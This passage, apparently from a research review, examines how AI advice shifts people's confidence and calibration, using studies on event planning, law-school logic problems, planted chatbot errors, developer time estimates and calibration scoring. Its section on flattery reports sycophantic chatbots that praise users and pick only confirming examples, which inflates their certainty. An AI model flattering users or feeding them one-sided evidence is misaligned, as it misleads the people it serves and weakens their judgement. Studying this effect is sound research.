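The opposite loop begins when someone takes credit for good results and blames the AI for bad ones. Their self-confidence rises more than their trust in the AI after a success, and falls less than their trust after a failure. Either way, their trust drops relative to their self-confidence, so they rely on the AI less over time, however good it is. They may eventually reject advice that would have corrected their mistakes.

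Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, found signs of this pattern of blame among 342 Chinese undergraduates who answered 24 questions on reasoning, data and the credibility of claims. One group worked alone, and another could consult ChatGPT running GPT-5.4. A third could also consult it, but then had to answer three questions about their own reasons and the AI's before giving a final answer. After learning whether they were right, students rated from 1 to 7 how far the result was due to their ability, their effort, the AI's advice and the difficulty of the task. Ren combined the ratings into an index:

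bias = ½ × [(own − outside, when right) + (outside − own, when wrong)]

"Own" is the average rating for ability and effort, and "outside" is the average for AI advice and difficulty. The index, which runs from −6 to 6, averaged 0.42 in the plain ChatGPT group and 0.21 in the group that had to reflect, so students favoured themselves only slightly.

Some of this blame was probably deserved. The plain ChatGPT group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong recommendations, compared with 40% in the reflection group, so the AI had contributed to more of that group's errors. Ren didn't test whether students who blamed the AI relied on it less on the next question, which would be the last step in the loop.

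Some of Ren's figures are also inconsistent with each other. In the plain ChatGPT group, students' final answers reportedly matched the AI's on 59% of questions and were right on 72%. But the AI was reportedly right on 66% of questions, and students accepted 62% of its wrong answers. At those rates, students who matched the AI on 59% of questions could have been right on at most about 51%. At least one of these numbers must be wrong or measure something else, which is a reason for caution about small differences elsewhere in the study.

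It is hard to say which loop is more common. *Following wrong suggestions* (2019) found that people blamed themselves less after a wrong suggestion from a computer than after one from a person. That fits the second loop slightly better, but people could still blame themselves more than they blame the computer. Someone might also say an error was the AI's fault and still feel worse about their own ability.

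### Planning events with a chatbot

Unlike the chess players, people who ask a chatbot for a plan or a draft are rarely told after each decision whether it was right. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025), Americans planned four events: a staff retreat, an open house to attract job candidates, a camping trip and a dinner party. Everyone who received advice on an event got essentially the same suggestions from GPT-4. The researchers had secretly removed at least one step from the advice, such as sending out invitations to the dinner party. Participants rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI from 1 to 7 before and after each plan, and the most complete plan for each event won $10.

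In the first study, 200 people could choose whether to see the advice, and they asked for it on 81% of events. An increase of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about 5, while the same increase in self-confidence divided them by about 5. Lee and Moray's rule would predict this if people gave the two ratings equal weight.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that the chess players ignored their confidence in the AI because it gave them moves without reasons, which left them little to judge it by. A written plan has many parts that a reader can assess. The truss experiment complicates this explanation, because its AI, like the chess AI, suggested one action at a time, yet both kinds of confidence mattered there too.

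In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive either advice on the second and third events or no advice. Everyone planned the first and fourth events alone. The next table compares people who received advice with people who started out equally confident but received none. The differences are in standard deviations and follow from the regression results in the paper.

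| Difference in confidence after planning | Started unsure (1 SD below average) | Started at average | Started sure (1 SD above) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, in the AI | +0.61 | +0.44 | +0.27 |
| Study 1, in oneself | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Study 2, in the AI | +0.38 | +0.24 | +0.10 |
| Study 2, in oneself | +0.11 | 0.00 | −0.11 |

Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raises people's confidence in both the AI and themselves. The evidence for increased confidence in the AI is good, since random assignment rules out differences between people who want advice and people who don't. The evidence for increased self-confidence is weaker, because on average people ended up equally sure of themselves with and without advice. Advice seems to have raised the self-confidence of those who started unsure, while those who started sure ended up slightly less sure. People who copied more of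 the advice became surer of themselves, but they chose how much to copy, so something else about them could explain the difference.

When people had a choice, those who declined advice grew surer of themselves than those who asked for it. Colombatto and colleagues offer two explanations. The one that fits better is that people talk up their own ability to justify having turned down help. The other is that finishing a plan alone showed people that they could do it, but those in the second study who received no advice also finished alone and had no similar gain. People who decline advice may also differ in some way that their first ratings missed.

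These changes didn't last. By the fourth event, people who had received advice were no more confident in themselves than people who hadn't, and the two groups' confidence in the AI did not clearly differ. Neither loop of blame can build up unless some of the change carries over from one event to the next. But the participants had seen only two pieces of advice, and nobody had told them whether their plans were good.

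Advice made the plans fuller but also made people more likely to leave out what the AI had left out.

| Group | Steps of a model plan included | Removed steps that people supplied themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1, asked for advice | 55% | 15% |
| Study 1, declined it | 27% | 30% |
| Study 2, received advice | 56% | 18% |
| Study 2, received none | 44% | 25% |

Many participants had copied the AI's text: in the first study, 53% of the plans by people who asked for advice were more than 80% similar to it, compared with 25% of the plans by people who received advice in the second study. GPT-4 also scored the plans, and it may have detected steps more easily in wording like its own. That could exaggerate how much fuller the advised plans were, but it can't easily explain why they lacked the removed steps.

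In the second study, people who were more confident in themselves wrote more complete plans, and advice didn't detectably change this link. But in the first study, among people who asked for advice, each additional standard deviation of self-confidence went with plans about 2 percentage points less complete. Among people who declined advice, the link was positive but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Colombatto and colleagues take the negative link as a sign that advice can disrupt people's insight into their own performance. A simpler explanation is that confident people copied less of the very detailed advice and so included fewer of its steps.

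### Confidence in the final answer

A person can become surer of an answer without becoming surer of their own ability, because the AI supports the answer. Taudien, Fügener and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of AI Advice on Human Confidence in Decision-Making*, measured this with 458 people who sorted 100 images into ten categories, such as breeds of dog. One group worked alone, a second saw suggestions from an AI that was right on 77% of the images, and a third saw both the suggestions and how certain the AI was. Participants rated their certainty about each final answer from 1 ("uncertain") to 4 ("certain").

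| Group | Average certainty | When wrong | When right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3.34 | 2.96 | 3.52 | 0.56 |
| AI's suggestion | 3.55 | 3.23 | 3.63 | 0.40 |
| Suggestion and AI confidence | 3.42 | 2.88 | 3.55 | 0.67 |

Some of the rise in certainty was justified, because people who saw the suggestions also got more images right. But the suggestions raised certainty more on wrong answers (by 0.26) than on right ones (by 0.11), so people's certainty became a worse guide to whether they were right. This remained true after the researchers allowed for how hard each image was. A suggestion that matches your own mistake feels like confirmation, and this was most likely to happen on images that misled both the person and the AI.

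When people also saw the AI's confidence, the gap between their confidence in right answers and in wrong ones became wider than without any advice. They had a reason to doubt some suggestions, and they became less certain mainly about answers that were wrong. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's self-confidence tends to move towards whatever confidence the AI displays, so the effect depends on the AI's confidence being informative.

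Other experiments also found that advice makes people surer of their answers. In Ren's experiment, students who used ChatGPT averaged 76 out of 100 in confidence, compared with 68 for those who worked alone. Their reported accuracy was also higher (72% compared with 66%), so most of the extra confidence may have been deserved. In *Trusting the AI rather than the expert?*, where people made sports predictions linked to the 2024 Olympics, any advice raised their confidence, and advice labelled as an AI's raised it slightly more than advice labelled as an expert's.

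### A seesaw, or both together?

How self-confidence moves with confidence in the AI depends largely on what people are rating. Confidence in a final answer should rise with confidence in the AI, because the AI helped to produce that answer. Confidence in doing the task alone can fall instead, as it did among Park and colleagues' essay writers while their trust in the chatbot rose. Colombatto and colleagues asked people how confident they had been "in planning this event", and participants may have differed in whether they counted the AI's help. An average change of zero could therefore mean that some people felt more capable with the AI and others felt less capable.

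When people choose between their own judgment and the AI's, their confidence in one seems more likely to fall as their confidence in the other rises. In the event-planning studies, the two moved in opposite directions only when people had decided for themselves whether to ask for advice. Errors can also lower both, as with the self-blaming chess player, and the person's reliance on the AI then depends on which falls further.

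The effect of AI help on confidence can also vary by language. In *Cross-lingual effects of AI-generated content on human work*, people wrote business emails with or without AI help and rated their confidence in the quality of the emails. AI help made no difference to confidence in English, lowered it by 0.33 standard deviations in Arabic and raised it by 0.37 in Chinese. The paper's explanation is Chinese participants' greater enthusiasm for AI, but the quality of the AI's writing in each language could also have contributed.

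The chess data could answer this more directly. Chong and colleagues published both ratings for every player after each of the 30 puzzles, so researchers could check whether a player's two ratings usually move in the same direction or in opposite ones. Separating the puzzles where players followed a bad suggestion from those where they made their own mistake would also show how they divide blame between themselves and the AI. The five-point scales would miss small changes, but they should show a loop strong enough to keep someone following a poor AI for ten or twenty puzzles.

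## Do people who use AI know how well they have done?

People tend to overestimate their scores on hard problems whether or not they have help. To find out whether AI makes this worse, researchers need to compare people who use it with similar people who don't.

*AI Makes You Smarter, But None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, *Computers in Human Behavior*, 2026; released in 2025 as *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*) reports two experiments. In the first experiment, 246 Americans worked on 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they had to message at least once per problem. On average, they got 13.0 problems right but thought they had got 16.5.

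That experiment had no group without AI, so the researchers compared its results with those of 3,543 people who had solved the same problems alone for a 2021 study by Jansen and colleagues. Those people averaged 9.5, about 3.5 points less than the ChatGPT users. Using a statistical model, the researchers also estimated that the ChatGPT users' upward bias was about twice that of the earlier group. But the two groups took part years apart, and only the ChatGPT users answered a question that began "Using the AI".

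The second experiment therefore included its own group without AI. The researchers promised all 452 participants a bonus for estimating their score accurately.

| Group | Actual score | Estimated score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, ChatGPT | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Experiment 2, ChatGPT | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Experiment 2, no AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

People without AI overestimated themselves just as much. Judging by the reported test statistics, ChatGPT could have reduced overestimation by up to about 0.9 points or increased it by up to about 0.7. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that AI improves people's performance but leads them to overestimate how well they did. Their second experiment supports the claim about performance much better than the claim about overestimation.

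Uneven exclusions still weaken the comparison. The researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI, mostly for finishing too fast, but only 5 of the 250 in the ChatGPT group. People who rush may judge their own performance differently from people who don't.

ChatGPT users do look worse when we compare the number of errors they thought they had made as a share of the number they actually made. They made 6.7 errors on average and thought they had made 2.9, or 43%. People without AI made 10.3 and thought they had made 6.4, or 62%. So someone who used ChatGPT would be more likely to think their answers didn't need checking.

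The confidence ratings people gave after each answer show the opposite pattern. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by about 18 points with ChatGPT and about 27 points without it. The slider ran from "unsure" to "certain", so these ratings aren't strictly probabilities. Both groups were only slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones (the average AUC for discrimination was 0.62 with ChatGPT and 0.61 without it).

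### Misjudging the AI

People could overestimate a joint score because they have lost track of their own performance, or because they think the AI is better than it is. In the first experiment, participants also estimated what ChatGPT would have scored alone and what they would have scored without it, so these explanations can be compared.

| Whose score | Estimate | Actual score | Overestimate |
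|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT alone | 17.74 | 13.65 | 4.1 |
| Themselves with ChatGPT | 16.50 | 12.98 | 3.5 |
| Themselves without ChatGPT | 11.61 | 9.45 (Jansen's participants) | 2.2 |

Suppose people took a share c of their answers from ChatGPT and worked out the rest alone. If they judged their joint score by combining their beliefs about ChatGPT and about themselves, then

estimated score = c × 17.74 + (1 − c) × 11.61

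actual score = c × 13.65 + (1 − c) × 9.45

With c = 0.8, the estimate is 16.5 and the actual score is 12.8, an overestimate of 3.7 points, close to the real overestimate of 3.5. These two mistaken beliefs are therefore enough to explain the whole error without any loss of self-monitoring. About nine-tenths of the error comes from the belief about ChatGPT.

The calculation is rough. It assumes that the problems people left to ChatGPT were no harder than the others. Some participants must also have given ChatGPT an impossible score above 20, because their answers are spread too widely for a 20-point scale. But the researchers divided people into four groups by score, and in two of those groups the spread was plausible. Those two groups put ChatGPT's score at 17.7 and 18.0.

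People failed to monitor ChatGPT's accuracy. Before starting, they expected it to solve 16.5 problems. By the end they thought it would have solved 17.7, even though it gets about a third of them wrong. Like the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments who received no feedback, they didn't learn how often the AI was wrong. Their estimate of their own score with ChatGPT also hardly changed, from 16.0 before they saw any problems to 16.5 afterwards.

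If this explanation is right, the overestimate should shrink as AI improves. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a current one would probably solve nearly all 20 problems. Someone who copied its answers and guessed a score of 16.5 would underestimate their score.

### Does AI remove the Dunning–Kruger effect?

People who do worst on a task tend to overestimate themselves most, while the best performers overestimate themselves only a little, or even underestimate themselves. Psychologists call this the Dunning–Kruger effect, after a 1999 paper by Kruger and Dunning. Some argue that it is a statistical artefact, for instance because low scores are partly due to bad luck, and people who don't know they were unlucky will guess too high.

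Fernandes and colleagues report that the effect disappears when people use ChatGPT. It doesn't disappear from the raw scores. In the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated themselves by 4.5 points and the highest-scoring group by 1.7. The claim depends on a model that tries to allow for luck. Each person has a skill θ, and

chance of solving a problem = Φ(θ)

the person's own estimate of that chance = Φ((θ + b) / σ)

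where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The bias b raises everyone's estimate. If σ is greater than 1, it also pulls people's estimates closer together, so that less skilled people overestimate themselves more. If σ is 1, only the shared bias remains, and the model counts this as no Dunning–Kruger effect.

The table uses the fitted values to calculate what two people would estimate, one who solves 6 out of 20 problems and one who solves 14.

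| Group | b | σ | Estimate by someone who solves 6 | Estimate by someone who solves 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen's participants, no AI | 0.23 | 1.78 | 8.7 | 13.3 |
| Experiment 1, ChatGPT | 0.45 | 1.01 | 9.4 | 16.7 |
| Experiment 2, no AI | 0.75 | 1.53 | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| Experiment 2, ChatGPT | 0.63 | 1.13 | 10.7 | 16.9 |

Only Jansen's participants show the full pattern, in which weaker performers overestimate how well they did and stronger performers underestimate it. In the second experiment, the plausible range for σ was 0.93 to 1.36 with ChatGPT and 1.18 to 1.96 without. Because these ranges overlap, it is safer to say that the effect was weaker with ChatGPT than to say that it disappeared.

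The Dunning–Kruger effect may be weaker with ChatGPT because ChatGPT removes most of the differences in skill. If everyone in the second experiment had the same chance of solving each problem, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 2.1 points with ChatGPT and 2.2 without. The actual figures were 2.4 and 3.6. Subtracting the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation from real differences between people of about 1.2 points with ChatGPT and 2.8 without. Low scorers in the ChatGPT group were therefore often unlucky with ChatGPT's answers, and few people in that group were unskilled in the sense that the Dunning–Kruger effect requires. Fernandes and colleagues similarly suggest that AI may have made people equally skilled but still unaware of how well they were doing.

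### People who know more about AI

Participants who used ChatGPT also answered 31 questions about their AI literacy, covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence".

Only technical understanding was clearly linked to overestimation in both experiments, with correlations of 0.21 in the first and 0.20 in the second. People one standard deviation above average in technical understanding overestimated their scores by roughly 0.7 points more than people with average understanding, though their actual scores were about the same. Critical appraisal had a weaker link, significant only in the second experiment, and practical use had no clear link in either.

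The questionnaire also measures what people say they know. People who rate themselves highly on one thing often rate themselves highly on others, so the correlation might have nothing to do with AI. The researchers didn't give the questionnaire to people who worked without ChatGPT, which would have helped to test this. If people who claimed more technical knowledge also overestimated themselves when working alone, knowing about AI would not be the cause.

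### When researchers plant the AI's mistakes

In the law-school experiments, ChatGPT made its own mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) planted the mistakes, so they could compare right and wrong advice on the same questions. The seven questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, and each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

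Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. A pooled analysis covered 1,372 people, but the most widely quoted figures come from the first experiment alone, which had 359.

| Accuracy | Alone | Chatbot would give right answer | Chatbot would give wrong answer |
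|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, people consulted the chatbot on about half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy from 47% to 33% when people worked alone. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, it lowered accuracy from 80% to 71% when the chatbot was right and from 20% to 12% when it was wrong.

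In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learnt after every question whether they had been right. They still followed most of the wrong advice, but they rejected 42% of it, compared with 20% among everyone else. They also accepted slightly more of the right advice. Since the same people received both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which helped. Some of the improvement probably came from thinking harder about the questions, because accuracy without the chatbot rose by 22 points too.

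Shaw and Nave emphasise that access to the chatbot raised people's confidence even though about half of its answers were wrong. But access also raised overall accuracy slightly, because right advice increased accuracy more than wrong advice reduced it. The next table averages accuracy across questions with right and wrong advice.

| Group | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
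| Experiment 1, alone | 45.8% | 65.3% | 19.5 points |
| Experiment 1, chatbot available | 51.3% | 77.0% | 25.7 points |
| Experiment 3, alone | 52.7% | 77.5% | 24.8 points |
| Experiment 3, chatbot available | 56.1% | 82.2% | 26.1 points |

On average, overconfidence rose by about six points in the first experiment, which is borderline given the size of the standard errors, and by only about one point in the third. But people in the third experiment were far more overconfident when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Their confidence was about 82% in both cases, while their accuracy was 74% when the chatbot was right and 38% when it was wrong, so they were overconfident by about 8 points and 44 points respectively.

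The higher confidence could again come from overestimating the AI. If people in the first experiment stayed 65% confident in the answers they worked out alone, they would need to be about 87% confident in the answers they checked with the chatbot to average 77%. That is very close to the 89% of law-school problems that Fernandes and colleagues' participants believed ChatGPT would solve. That belief may even have been reasonable for an ordinary chatbot, and people in the first experiment had no way of knowing that the researchers had tampered with theirs.

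### Other explanations

Welsch suggests in the press release that people overestimated their scores because they engaged so little with ChatGPT. According to Aalto University, they usually sent one message per problem and accepted the answer, which would give them few clues about how well they were doing.

The experiments give this explanation little support. Participants in the first one sent 11,944 messages about 4,920 problems, an average of 2.4 per problem, although a few heavy users could account for much of that. People who described relying heavily on ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 points, while those who described it as a partner and talked about solving the problems together overestimated theirs by 5.1. People without AI, who had to do all the thinking themselves, overestimated their scores by as much as ChatGPT users did. A direct test would randomly assign some people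 to discuss each problem at length and others to send a single message.

Fluent writing might also make wrong answers convincing. In an article from Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw notes that AI answers sound confident and show few signs of doubt. This fits the finding that people were equally confident with right and wrong advice. But the chatbot explained all its answers fluently, so that finding can't separate the effect of the writing from the effect of getting an answer from an AI. In the image-sorting experiment by Taudien and colleagues, the AI's suggestions made people more certain of their wrong answers without any fluent text, since the AI only named a category.

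A third possibility is that people take credit for the AI's work. Nave and Shaw use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, and Nave says people can do this without noticing. They didn't ask participants in their experiments whose answer they thought they were giving, so the results can't show whether participants mistook the AI's answers for their own.

Participants in Fernandes and colleagues' study do not seem to have mistaken ChatGPT's work for their own. If they had, their estimate of how well they would score without it should have risen after the task, but it was 11.6 both before and after. They also thought that ChatGPT had added about 4.9 points to their score, while the comparison with Jansen's participants suggests that it added about 3.5, so if anything they gave it too much credit.

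The best evidence that AI does harm self-assessment is in *Accurate but Not Confident or Confident but Not Accurate* (Cheatle and Banks, 2026). They gave people different kinds of help with diagnostic decisions and found that those who worked unaided were the best calibrated. Help with judgement made people overconfident, while help with both memory and judgement made them underconfident. Overestimating the AI could explain the overconfidence, but not easily the underconfidence. People who no longer had to remember the facts of a case may have felt less able to vouch for the answer. By contrast, in the event-planning study by Colombatto and colleagues, advice didn't detectably change the link between people's confidence and the quality of their plans.

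### Judging how much time AI saves

People at work often have no score to estimate, but they do form opinions about how much faster AI makes them. Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared such opinions with measured times in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects that they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025.

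Before starting, the programmers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had reduced it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, their estimate afterwards was off by 22 percentage points.

The programmers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the real times at about 0.6, so they could tell long tasks from short ones. But they misjudged how their times with AI compared with their times without it. Nobody did the same task both ways, so they never saw that comparison. Each programmer did only about eight tasks with AI and eight without, and a difference of 19% would be hard to notice among tasks of such varied length. They seem to have relied on what they expected at the start, much as the ChatGPT users did when estimating their scores.

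AI may also have made the work feel faster by making it easier. In screen recordings, programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up when they could use AI, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output or doing nothing visible. Some said working with AI took less effort. If they judged time partly by effort, they would have underestimated how long those tasks took.

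The slowdown finding is out of date, and it came from programmers who knew large, complex projects very well. A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original trial.

| Programmers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
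| New programmers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the newer figures probably understate how much AI helped. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had left out tasks they wouldn't want to do without AI. Lower pay probably made this worse. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

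If the figure for returning programmers is about right, their old belief that AI saved them 20% of their time would now be nearly correct. But the tools could have improved while the programmers' beliefs stayed the same. The follow-up doesn't compare beliefs with measured times, so we don't know whether they have become better judges of their own speed.

People's estimates of how much AI helps them seem to have risen as the tools have improved. In an early 2026 survey by METR (2026), 349 technical workers gave a median estimate that AI made them three times as fast, which would cut the time for a task by 67%. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. Both estimates could be right, because AI makes it quick to do things that weren't worth the time before, such as building an interactive dashboard for a small dataset.

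METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave lower estimates of added value than any other group. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. They could inspect public work by two of the seven, and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

### Flattery

A chatbot can also raise people's opinion of themselves without helping them do anything. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied 3,285 people who had brief conversations with chatbots. Talking to sycophantic chatbots, which flattered people and agreed with them, made people more likely to see themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A short chat is very unlikely to have made anyone more intelligent, so the increase in their self-ratings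 was probably unjustified, even for people who really were above average.

Sycophantic chatbots also made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. According to Rathje and colleagues, the extra certainty seems to have come from one-sided facts rather than from praise and validation, which made the conversations more enjoyable. People also considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased, so they had little reason to discount what they heard.

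*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows that selective evidence can make even a perfectly rational person too confident. Suppose someone is trying to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. They consider "even numbers going up by twos" and "any three even numbers" equally likely, but the actual rule is the second. For simplicity, suppose 10 sequences fit the narrow rule and 100 fit the broad one, including those 10.

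If the person guesses the narrow rule, an agreeable chatbot gives them an example that fits it, such as 8-10-12. Such an example has a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the broad one, so the person's belief in the narrow rule rises from 50% to 91% after one example and to 99% after two. Their only mistake is assuming that the chatbot chose the examples without regard to their guess.

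If a chatbot chose at random from all 100 sequences, 90% of the time it would show people one that breaks the narrow rule, and they would discover their mistake at once. After a single example, their belief in the correct rule would rise from 50% to 91% on average.

With the agreeable chatbot, people become surer of their guesses, but their average belief in the correct rule stays at 50%. Half of them guess the narrow rule, and their belief in the correct one drops to 9%. The other half guess correctly and get examples from all 100 sequences, which raises their belief in the correct rule to 91% on average. Batista and Griffiths prove that, in general, average belief in the correct rule doesn't rise when people's chance of guessing a rule equals their belief in it.

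They then tested 557 people on this task, using GPT-5.1. The correct rule was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right.

| How the chatbot chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
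| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses. The increase in confidence was small, but almost nobody had found the rule. People who saw random examples lost a great deal of confidence, and most of them were right to, because about 70% still hadn't found the rule. In that group, 16% dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, but the dropouts are unlikely to explain a difference of more than 60 points.

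A fifth group talked to a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking and make them feel intelligent. In this group, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than in the group with the uninstructed chatbot. As in Rathje and colleagues' experiments, the choice of evidence seems to have misled people more than the praise did.

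## Does the AI leave people better or worse calibrated once it is gone?

Someone who overestimates a score they earned with ChatGPT may only be overestimating ChatGPT. That error matters less once they work alone again, but the AI may also have changed how sure they are of their own answers. Two experiments measured people's self-confidence before they saw an AI's predictions and again after the researchers took the AI away. In one, the AI's confidence probably made most people slightly worse calibrated. In the other, an AI that understated its accuracy made people better calibrated.

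### Self-confidence moves towards the AI's

In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 Americans guessed whether people earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and years of education. They answered 40 questions alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. For each question, they moved a slider to show their answer and how sure they were of it, from 51% to 100%. In the middle stage, they did this before seeing the AI's answer and confidence, so their ratings still reflected their own judgement.

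The AI was right on 32 of its 40 questions (80%) and averaged 80.4% confidence, so its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy. Participants were right only 64% of the time. The researchers measured the gap between each person's average self-confidence and the AI's 80.4%, and compared it with that person's gap in the first stage. The table shows how much the gap shrank, in standard deviations.

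| Group | While the AI was there | After it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| No outcome feedback | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Outcome feedback after every question | 0.32 | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Everyone | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Without feedback, people kept almost four-fifths of the shift when they went back to working alone. Feedback weakened the shift, probably because people kept seeing how often they were wrong. Some of the shift may have remained, since 0.18 is in the same direction and the test could have missed a small effect.

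The lasting change was small in any case. Among people who used the AI as an adviser, the gaps had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points in the middle stage. If they varied about as much in the other stages, a change of 0.30 standard deviations is about 1.5 percentage points of confidence.

The shift didn't differ significantly between people who used the AI as an adviser, people who worked under a rule that picked whichever answer had the higher confidence, and people who only watched while the AI decided. The researchers suggest that people imitate the confidence they see, as people in earlier studies did with each other.

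However, no group worked without an AI for all three stages. Most participants started less sure than the AI, so some of the shift could be confidence that grew with practice. The researchers point out that some people who started above 80% came down, which practice alone wouldn't explain. But people with unusually high confidence ratings in one stage tend to have lower ones in the next by chance. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy but not for realistic confidence, so they may also have copied the AI's way of using the scale without feeling any surer.

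### Why the same pull can help or harm

Suppose that working with an AI closes a share k of the distance between a person's confidence and the confidence on display:

new confidence = old confidence + k × (AI confidence − old confidence)

Ana and Ben are invented users who both start out 70% sure of their answers. Ana is underconfident because she is right 78% of the time, while Ben is overconfident because he is right only 62% of the time. The table uses k = 0.4, a much stronger pull than in the experiment, to make the effect easier to see.

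| User | Accuracy | Confidence at first | After an AI that shows 80% | After an AI that shows 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 78% | 70% (8 points too low) | 74% (4 too low) | 66% (12 too low) |
| Ben | 62% | 70% (8 points too high) | 74% (12 too high) | 66% (4 too high) |

The AI that shows 80% halves Ana's error and increases Ben's by half. The AI that shows 60% does the reverse. Knowing that someone is overconfident isn't enough to predict whether an AI will help or harm their calibration. If Ben had started at 90%, the AI that shows 80% would have helped by lowering his confidence to 86%. A shift improves someone's average calibration when it moves their confidence towards their accuracy and doesn't overshoot by more than the original error.

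In the last stage of *As Confidence Aligns*, 194 of the 270 participants (72%) were, like Ben, overconfident but less sure than the AI had been, so any pull towards 80% took them further from their real accuracy. A moderate pull would have helped the 47 who were underconfident and the 29 who were overconfident and surer than the AI.

The evidence that people became worse calibrated is weaker than the evidence that their confidence moved. Among the 194 people, those whose confidence was closer to the AI's had a larger expected calibration error (a correlation of −0.72 between the error and the distance from the AI's confidence). But this is nearly true by definition, because if someone's confidence is between their accuracy and the AI's 80%, moving it closer to 80% moves it further from their accuracy. Comparing the average error in the first and last stages would test more directly whether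 calibration got worse.

The researchers also checked whether more accurate people were more confident. The correlation was weak at the start (0.17) and close to zero in the last stage (0.03). With 270 people, a drop of that size could still be due to chance.

### Splitting the Brier score

The paper suggests giving overconfident people an AI that displays lower confidence. Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, came close to testing this in a preregistered experiment, with the main analysis plan published in advance. They had 300 novices look at images of white blood cells and state the probability that each was a blast. Blasts are immature cells, and too many of them can be a sign of cancer.

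The experiment measured people's judgements with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a blast and 0 for any other cell. Lower scores are better. The score splits into parts that separate calibration from discrimination:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

calibration error = Σ w_k × (p_k − q_k)²

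discrimination = Σ w_k × (q_k − q)²

uncertainty = q × (1 − q)

The groups are the same kind used for the expected calibration error. For each group k, w_k is its share of all judgements, p_k is its average stated probability and q_k is the share of its cells that were blasts. The overall share of blasts, q, was one half in this experiment, so uncertainty was always 0.25. Statisticians call the calibration error "reliability" and discrimination "resolution", which is confusing because a low reliability score is good.

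Three hypothetical judges, each right on about 70% of the cells, show how the parts work. A judgement of exactly 50% counts as a coin toss.

| Judge | Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90% or 10% on every cell | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Cautious | 70% or 30% on every cell | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Selective | 90% or 10% on the easier half, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

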